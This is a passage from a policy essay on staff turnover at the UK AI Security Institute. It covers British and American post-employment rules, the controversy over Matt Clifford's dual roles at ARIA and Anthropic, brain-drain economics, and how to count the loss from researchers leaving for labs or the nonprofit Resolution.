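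AISI also relies on the labs to provide unreleased models voluntarily, so even a researcher who plans to stay for twenty years may hesitate to offend them. Limits on later employment would not remove this pressure. The European AI Office should feel it less because it can demand information by law, although its contract staff know that most of them will need another employer within six years.

Nobody could check for favouritism at AISI the way Tabakovic and Wollmann did in patent decisions, because they had a huge number of decisions to study and AISI evaluated only 16 models in its first year. If two testers later joined the same lab, an analyst might have three or four of their reports on its models to compare with their colleagues' work, far too few to tell bias from chance. It is more practical to prevent favouritism, for example by fixing the scoring rules before each test and having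 a second person with no connection to the lab write the conclusions.

Conflicts of interest are easier to resolve when they come from investments than when they come from career ambitions. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023, he agreed to sell his investments in Anthropic and three other AI companies. A researcher whose conflict comes from a possible job offer can't remove it by selling something.

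### The British rules

Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, civil servants may need permission before they accept an outside job. The rules cover people on fixed-term contracts and secondments as well as permanent staff. They apply for two years after a senior civil servant leaves, and normally for one year for other staff. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, must wait at least three months before starting a new job, but lower grades have no minimum wait.

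Officials below the top two levels have to apply only if they meet one of seven triggers. These include any official dealings with the new employer in the previous two years, and access to commercially sensitive information about its competitors. An AISI tester moving to a frontier lab would usually meet both, because the institute tests models from several companies. The tester's department can then approve the move, impose a waiting period of up to two years from the tester's last day, or forbid certain activities such as lobbying.

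When officials apply to take outside jobs, departments publish summaries of the decisions only for senior civil servants. The 15 people whose temporary appointments AISI reported in 2025 were paid or graded at that level, so there should be some public record of their next jobs if they have to apply. Most research engineers probably rank lower, so a dozen of them could join OpenAI without the government publishing anything about it.

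The table gives five of the ten cases that DSIT published for the period from January 2025 to March 2026.

| Former post | New employer | Days between jobs | Limit on lobbying the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy director, AI international policy | Anthropic | 18 | One year, with exceptions |
| Head of AI engineering | Anthropic | 1 | None listed |
| Director, AI policy | Nscale, a data centre company | Not given | One year |
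| Head of AI incubation | Tony Blair Institute | 13 | One year |
| Director of communications | England and Wales Cricket Board | 16 | One year |

The communications director who went to the cricket board received a lobbying ban, but James Lowe, the engineer who went to Anthropic, did not. The difference makes some sense because an engineer's job seldom involves persuading ministers. DSIT did tell Lowe not to use privileged information from his time in government. That condition is more important for a technical expert, but nobody outside Anthropic could easily tell whether a member of its technical staff had broken it.

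The department seems to take more care over some decisions than others. One decision, on an official who joined a university association, still had a placeholder instead of the new employer's name and gave the length of the lobbying ban as "6 months/one year".

A separate committee, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), used to advise on the most senior cases. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) concerned Liam Booth-Smith, a former Downing Street chief of staff who wanted to join Anthropic. ACOBA reasoned that much of what he knew had lost its value after eleven months and a change of government. It still barred him from dealing with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf until two years after he left office, though officials could contact him. The head of AI engineering had far more technical knowledge but faced far fewer restrictions. The British system appears designed mainly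 to limit influence rather than to protect information, which is an AI tester's most valuable asset.

### What changed in 2025

ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that its former chair Eric Pickles had called it "dead in the water". Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards, and the most senior officials to the Civil Service Commission. The Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) explains that departments still handle the vast majority of applications, so little changed directly for AISI's researchers. The main difference for them is that the Commission now audits how departments decide.

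Pat McFadden, the minister behind the changes, also wanted quicker decisions for low-risk jobs, such as those in academia. He asked the Commission to consider late applications from people who admitted their mistake, because refusing them let rule-breakers start work without any conditions. Under the rules published that October, the government would still not normally accept late applications.

ACOBA's last chair doubted that moving its work to other bodies would achieve much unless ministers also simplified and strengthened the rules, according to Civil Service World's *The end of Acoba*. The main weakness is enforcement. In *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, Allott (2026) reported that a July review by the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, found no meaningful penalty for breaking the rules beyond bad publicity. The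 commission proposed a public register of serious breaches and asked the Cabinet Office to look into sanctions, including some against employers. Penalties for employers might work well in AI, because a lab that wants government contracts has more to lose than an engineer who has already left government.

The Civil Service Commission published its first audit of departments in September 2026. In November it published a review of the rules for senior staff, with recommendations for modernising them.

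### The American rules

US criminal law limits what former officials may do, and breaking those limits can lead to prison. The main statute restricts what they may say to the government and on whose behalf, but not where they may work. It does not stop a government tester from joining an AI lab, as Elizabeth Kelly did after running the US AI Safety Institute.

Former federal employees may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years if they took no substantial part but the matter was under their official responsibility in their last year. For a year, senior officials also may not contact their old agency to influence it on any subject. In 2025 that rule generally applied to officials whose basic pay was at least about $195,000, excluding the supplement for expensive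 cities, so most of CAISI's scientists probably earned too little to be covered.

The statute has an exception that suits AI testing unusually well. Former officials may contact the government solely to provide scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures that the agency accepts. A former CAISI researcher could therefore explain a new model's weaknesses to old colleagues, but could not ask them for a more favorable report on it. This way, the government might regain some of the knowledge it lost when the researcher left.

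A separate law requires officials who are negotiating for an outside job to stay out of government matters that would affect the prospective employer's finances. This addresses the risk of favouritism more directly than a ban on later lobbying does, but it applies only once negotiations begin. The patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them, so favouritism could start well before any negotiation.

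### Matt Clifford's two jobs

Matt Clifford was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends British public money on high-risk science. He also wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and in January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities, an unpaid direct appointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). He stepped down as adviser later that year but stayed at ARIA.

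In September 2026 the UK's former AI tsar joined Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America and planned to remain ARIA's chair, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. The science minister's letter to MPs (McDonald, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened inside government.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials learn that Clifford intends to join Anthropic |
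| August | The department agrees safeguards that let him keep both jobs |
| 2 September | His new job becomes public |
| 4 September | The chair of the Commons science committee objects |
| 6 September | He decides to resign from ARIA |
| 6 November | End of the transition period as chair |

Clifford wasn't leaving, so officials assessed this conflict under a code of conduct for board members of public bodies, not the rules on jobs after government. They had about a month to consider the case before the public heard of it, and decided that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company.

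In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". Much of ARIA's research involves AI, and she asked what would stop ARIA's commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that Clifford resigned as ARIA chair so that his new role at Anthropic would not become "a distraction". *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) cites a Guardian report that pressure from senior MPs forced him out. There is no public evidence that he favoured Anthropic while at ARIA.

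The safeguards for Clifford's last two months were stricter. He had to stay out of any decision about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree to any partnership with the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight on how it had applied the safeguards.

Those terms show why recusal, or standing aside from particular decisions, works badly when a chair's other job overlaps heavily with the agency's work. A chair who joined a shipping company might miss one meeting a year, but one who joins a frontier lab has to stand aside from much of an AI-heavy agency's business while the agency still pays for a chair. To protect its reputation, ARIA also banned partnerships with Anthropic and so gave up any benefit they would have brought to its research.

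Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. McDonald listed the new safeguards and promised to consider strengthening the department's procedures, but did not say which conflicts, if any, recusal could not solve. In a separate letter, the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and major technology companies.

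AISI could face the same problem on a smaller scale whenever a researcher starts discussing a job with a lab. A large team can easily take that person off the lab's tests, but in a team of five, where one person runs the cyber tests and every frontier lab is a possible employer, doing so could stop the work. The institute might then prefer not to ask about job talks, which would be worse.

### Do strict rules keep experts away?

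The usual objection to tighter rules is that good people will refuse government jobs if they can't easily leave them. McFadden said the old system's delays put people off. Gisela Stuart, who heads the Civil Service Commission, wrote that long waits can also discourage people from engaging with the process (Stuart, 2026). The Ethics and Integrity Commission warned that a more punitive system could damage the civil service's resilience, according to Allott. These are plausible judgements by people who know the system, but none of them includes a count of the candidates the system has lost.

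Some evidence suggests that officials care about such limits. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied the US federal pay threshold above which officials may not contact their old agency for a year after leaving. They found an unusual number of salaries just below it. At the agencies where outside jobs were most tempting, they estimated that about a third of regulators were holding down their pay to avoid the restriction, giving up about 5% of what they could have earned. This suggests that such limits might lead experts at an AI institute to turn down promotion, as well as deter candidates from applying.

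A ban on lobbying does little to deter most AI researchers, since few of them want to lobby. An unpaid waiting period is a stronger deterrent because it lowers their average pay, especially after a short stay. Someone who earns £115,000 a year at AISI for two years and then waits three months without pay averages about £102,000 a year over the whole period. A one-year wait lowers the average to about £77,000, and the two-year maximum lowers it to £57,500, half the advertised salary.

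Waiting periods may also protect less in AI than in other fields. At Tarassenko's rate of three model generations a year, a three-month wait covers less than one generation. A year-long wait would outdate much of a tester's knowledge of particular models, along with the skills the new employer wanted and anything useful the leaver might have passed back to the government. Knowledge of how the government designs its tests would probably last longer.

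The government could reduce the deterrent by paying people while they wait. British departments can already do this, after consulting the Cabinet Office, if they have no other suitable work to offer. Three months' pay on a £115,000 salary is £28,750 before employer costs. Paying five leavers a year would cost AISI about £144,000, or 0.2% of its £66 million budget. AISI could also limit the wait to people who had recently tested the new employer's models or seen its competitors' secrets, and state the terms in its job adverts.

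## How should a departure be counted?

When a researcher leaves AISI for a nonprofit, the head of a testing team loses a colleague and needs to know whether AISI can still run its cyber tests next month. Someone who cares only about AI safety worldwide may see no loss if the researcher's knowledge still benefits the public. Both can be right. Evidence of diffusion shows whether the public still benefits from that knowledge, but not whether AISI can still run the tests.

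An account of a departure therefore needs to record its effects separately for the institute, the whole state and the public interest. The public interest here means the interest of everyone, in any country, who benefits from safer AI.

| Destination | Institute | Whole state | Public interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agency | Loses the person's work until a successor is fully trained | Depends on whom the agency would otherwise have hired | Depends on which job matters more |
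| Frontier lab | Same loss | Loses the work, but may get some advice back | Depends on whether the person makes models safer or only speeds up their release |
| Nonprofit | Same loss | Loses the work, but can use anything the nonprofit publishes | May gain if the research goes better there |
| Abroad or outside AI | Same loss | Usually loses, unless the person joins an ally that shares results | May gain abroad if the new country had fewer experts, but AI safety gains little from a move outside AI |

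The three entries should not be added together. The institute is part of the state, and the state's work serves the public, so a total would count the same loss more than once.

### A post that stays empty for six months

Suppose a tester leaves AISI, the post stays empty for six months, and the successor is half as productive for the next six. The institute loses 0.5 person-years of work in the first half of the year and 0.25 in the second, or 0.75 in total. The loss is the same whether the tester moves to GCHQ, joins Anthropic or leaves the field. The institute also saves six months' salary, about £57,500 for someone on £115,000, which might pay for some contract work in the meantime.

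If the tester moves to another agency, the state gets a full year of the tester's work there. But that agency would probably have hired somebody anyway, so it gains only the difference between the tester's work and what that other person would have done.

| What the other agency would have had without the tester | Its gain (person-years) | Result for the state (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good recruit | 0 | −0.75 |
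| A recruit half as productive | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| An equally good recruit who started nine months later | 0.75 | 0 |
| Nobody all year | 1 | +0.25 |

The table assumes that the tester works at full strength from the first day and that a day's work is worth the same in both places. If the tester needs six months at half strength to learn the new job, the agency gets 0.25 less, and even the bottom row falls to zero. A move within government can therefore still involve a loss.

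The result also depends on where AISI finds the successor. If the successor comes from another department, that department then has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third. With three linked vacancies like this one, the state would lose 2.25 person-years, before counting the original tester's new work.

When the tester goes to a lab or a nonprofit, the state's loss of 0.75 person-years is offset only by what it still gains from the tester's work. One day a week of advice is worth 0.2 person-years a year, so it would take nearly four years to make up the loss. In the long run, the quality of the successor may matter more than the gap. If the successor remains a quarter less productive than the tester, the institute loses another 0.75 person-years every three years.

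### What would have happened otherwise

The example assumes that the tester would otherwise have stayed and worked as well as before, which is often wrong. Many of AISI's senior staff have had 24-month appointments, and someone who resigns three months before such an appointment ends would soon have left a vacancy anyway. If AISI would not have started recruiting until the post was empty, the early resignation causes no net loss, because the successor also reaches full strength three months sooner. The loss is considerably larger if AISI would have lined up a successor in advance.

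A second comparison starts before the tester joined. Some people take a government job because they expect they can later leave for a better-paid one. A rule that made leaving harder would keep staff longer but might deter some people from joining. Suppose 20 people a year join an institute and stay three years on average, which gives it a steady staff of 60. If a strict waiting period raised the average stay to four years but cut the number of joiners to 12 a year, the staff would shrink to 48. The rule would increase the staff only if more than 15 people a year still joined.

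This effect is probably weak for the most senior recruits. A scientist who has already led a team at Google DeepMind doesn't need AISI's name on a CV to get a job at a lab. The effect could be much stronger for someone who has just finished a doctorate.

### Brain drain and brain circulation

Economists have argued for decades about the same problem in brain drain, the emigration of skilled people, especially from poorer countries. Docquier and Rapoport (2012) review the debate in *Globalization, Brain Drain, and Development*. In the late 1960s, economists generally saw little harm to the countries that people left, and stressed that skilled migrants add to knowledge the whole world can use. In the 1970s, Jagdish Bhagwati and others concentrated on the people left behind and found serious losses. Much of the disagreement came from whether each side counted the effects on the whole world or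 on the people left behind.

Since the late 1990s economists have asked when emigration might benefit the country of origin. One way it could is by encouraging more people to study in the hope of leaving, since some of them then stay. Docquier and Rapoport illustrate this with a generation of 100 people, of whom 20 get degrees. Half of the graduates emigrate, and so do 10 of the other 80 people. Graduates then make up 12.5% of those who remain. If graduates had emigrated only as often as everyone else, fewer people would have studied, and the share would have been about 13%. On this estimate, the country has lost only about 4% of its human capital, even though half its graduates left.

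The estimate behind that example comes from comparing 127 developing countries, which differ in many other ways. Fiji provides better evidence that the prospect of leaving leads people to get more education. After a military coup in 1987, many skilled Fijians of Indian ancestry emigrated, and others studied harder to qualify for visas under Australia's points system. Those of Indian ancestry who stayed became better educated than comparable ethnic Fijians, which had not been true before the coup.

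Still, most countries seem to lose. The winners in Docquier and Rapoport's survey generally had few graduates to begin with and fewer than 20% of them abroad. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil made modest gains, while many small and medium-sized countries in Africa and Central America had significant losses. The developing world as a whole came out ahead because the winners were so large. *The brain drain from developing countries* (Docquier, 2014) also concluded that losers far outnumbered winners.

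The gains can take a long time to arrive. Suppose 5% of a country's people get degrees and only graduates emigrate. If the share of graduates who leave doubles from 10% to 20%, the published estimates imply that graduates fall from 4.5% of the remaining population to 4.3% after ten years, then rise to 5.0% in the long run. If the share doubles from 40% to 80%, graduates fall from 3.1% of the remaining population to 1.3% even in the long run.

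The 20% threshold doesn't show how much turnover an AI institute can accept, because it measures the share of all living graduates who are abroad rather than the share who leave each year. The reasons behind it are more useful. VoxDev's *International migration* suggests that a country needs schools and universities that can expand to meet the extra demand for training, and enough uncertainty about emigration that some of those who train for it end up staying. For AISI, the equivalent of the first condition is having jobs to offer. It was advertising no technical vacancies in November 2026, so people attracted by the prospect of a later lab job had no technical post to apply for.

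The prospect of leaving can also push people towards the wrong skills. Docquier and Rapoport give the example of doctors who hope to emigrate and so specialise in caring for old people, when their own country needs children's doctors. A young tester who hopes for a lab job might choose work that labs pay for, such as breaking a model's safeguards, instead of studying how AI affects public services.

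Emigrants can also help their home countries from abroad, or come back. *Brain Circulation* (Saxenian, 2002) uses that phrase for the two-way movement of engineers between Silicon Valley and their home countries, chiefly India, China and Taiwan. In Saxenian's survey of foreign-born professionals in the valley, published by the Public Policy Institute of California, half of the respondents who were running start-ups had also set up subsidiaries, joint ventures or other business operations in their home countries. This is much stronger evidence than the survey's other well-known result, that 76% of the Indian and 73% of the Chinese professionals would consider starting a business at home, because many people who intend to return never do.

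Some did return, though, and returnees from the United States started a large fraction of the companies in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park. Policy may have helped, since Taiwan and mainland China actively promoted links with their emigrants, while India mostly did not and had fewer returning founders.

A government gains from a researcher leaving and returning only if what they learn more than makes up for the years away. A researcher with ten years left to give the state who spends two of them at a lab must come back 25% more productive to do as much for the state as if they had stayed. After four years away, they must be 67% more productive. AI changes fast enough that two years at a lab might well teach someone that much, but lab pay gives most people a reason not to return.

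### Moves inside the British state

AISI's leaders have often moved around government, and the published staffing figures would misdescribe nearly all of these moves. AISI lost its director when Oliver Ilott was promoted within DSIT in August 2025, but he remained responsible for the institute, so his knowledge of it was still in use. A year later he took charge of the AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026), and the UK government gave that taskforce the job of driving its overall AI strategy. This second move looks like a gain for the state as a whole, unless another official with the same background was available.

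Adam Beaumont's official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions leading an AI research lab. He moved from GCHQ to run AISI and returned to a previous position at GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete took over at AISI the same month, so the post was vacant briefly, if at all. If de Zoete worked at half effectiveness for his first six months, AISI lost about 0.25 person-years, and GCHQ got back someone who had spent a year running a body that tests frontier models.

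If Jade Leung split her year as the prime minister's adviser evenly between Downing Street and AISI, the institute lost half a year of its chief technology officer's time. In the Cabinet Office's announcement of her new roles, the AI minister credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Those are gains to the state if another adviser would not have achieved them, but they are quite different from what AISI lost, and nobody can convert them into an equivalent number of model tests.

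De Zoete is the clearest case of someone returning from outside government. After helping to set up the institute, he was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* says he left in July 2024 and became a visiting fellow at an AI governance centre in Oxford. He returned in March 2026 and was AISI's director five months later. In 2025, he would have been counted as a loss. But he had never been on AISI's staff before his return, and there appears to be no public record of a former AISI employee who took a job outside government and then returned.

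A government can also lose technical work without any departures. When the government broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the Institute for Government warned that moving responsibilities around would "create more uncertainty and lead to a loss of focus". If each of 100 technical staff lost one week to new systems and meetings about the move, AISI would lose nearly two person-years of work, more than it would lose from two departures in the example above.

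### Evidence that knowledge has spread

To show diffusion, an analyst needs to find something useful that reached the public or the state after the person left and would not have done so otherwise. Continued advice is the easiest form of diffusion to record. A title such as adviser or vice-chair shows only that the institute may ask for help. Better evidence would be the number of days worked and an example of a test or decision that the advice changed. AISI already uses secondments and consulting contracts, so it could keep such a record without creating a new kind of appointment.

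Joint research is also good evidence if it began after the move. A paper with authors from AISI and a leaver's new employer may describe work that they finished before the move.

Methods can spread too, though it is often hard to say who spread them. When AISI began studying AI control (limiting the damage a model could do even if it tried to cause harm), no developer had such protections in place. OpenAI and Anthropic now run monitors of this kind, according to *Reflections on AISI*. AISI's published research may have influenced them, or the companies may have reached the same idea themselves, and neither would have required anyone to leave AISI.

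The training course that Peter Wallich developed at AISI with a colleague raises a similar problem. Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk, now works at the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit. The course has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. If the course still runs, the state has kept some of Wallich's knowledge, but the course began before Wallich left, so it is not a benefit of the departure. Wallich's new job might benefit Britain, since it includes mentoring AI safety researchers there as well as in the United States. Counting that benefit would require knowing whether those researchers would have found equally good mentors anyway, and whether any went on to work for the British government.

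A list of former staff and their new employers is not enough to decide how their departures should be counted. Even if it names thirty people at well-known labs and nonprofits, it doesn't show whether any of them still talk to AISI. Such lists also tend to leave out people who moved to obscure jobs. AISI publishes the reverse kind of list, which describes its technical staff as coming from leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs. That list is useful for judging their experience, but it doesn't show what they brought with them or prove that the labs they left gained from losing them.

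An alumni list is still a sensible place to start. An institute could write to everyone on it once a year and ask whether they had advised a government, worked with former colleagues or applied to return. Those who had would be more likely to reply, so the institute should also publish the response rate.

### Was the founding of Resolution a loss?

The departures to Resolution, a new nonprofit, were a loss for AISI. Its chief scientist and at least four other researchers moved there, and much of their work went to California. The best argument that distance will matter comes from Resolution's founders, who think science goes fastest when talented people are "in the same building, talking regularly".

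The founders also expect organisations that swap ideas only every six months to do so very few times before superintelligence arrives. AISI's remaining researchers now work in a separate organisation, and most of them are eight time zones from Berkeley.

The state's loss from a departure depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Irving was moving back to California for family reasons, so the realistic alternative was probably a job at a Bay Area lab or nonprofit with no link to AISI. Compared with that, his advisory role is a gain. He also offered to talk to candidates for his old job. If that cut a six-month vacancy to three months, it would save AISI 0.25 person-years, the equivalent of 15 months of advice at one day a week. If Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau would otherwise have stayed, the state has lost their work and gets only Resolution's publications in return.

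The argument that the public gains from their departure depends on the kind of work they do. Irving wrote that some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside government, and some because AISI is an independent group of talented people. Alignment theory seems to be mostly the second kind, so leaving government should harm it less than it would harm testing. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking for results that could be misused. It also wants to spend heavily on AI systems that do research, and to raise at least ten times its initial funding if the early work succeeds, which a small government team could hardly do.

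The public may not gain, however. The founders acknowledge that labs may not share their most advanced models with an outside group unless it invests heavily in security, whereas AISI already gets some models before release. Junior researchers may also have fewer places to learn, since Resolution wants experienced staff. Its $160 million grant might otherwise have paid for other alignment research, just as the agency in the vacancy example might have hired someone else.

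The move looks like a definite loss to AISI, a smaller loss to the British state and a possible gain to the public. The public gain is still a forecast. If AISI adopted a Resolution method for its own work, that would be good evidence of the gain, especially if the researchers could not have developed the method in London.
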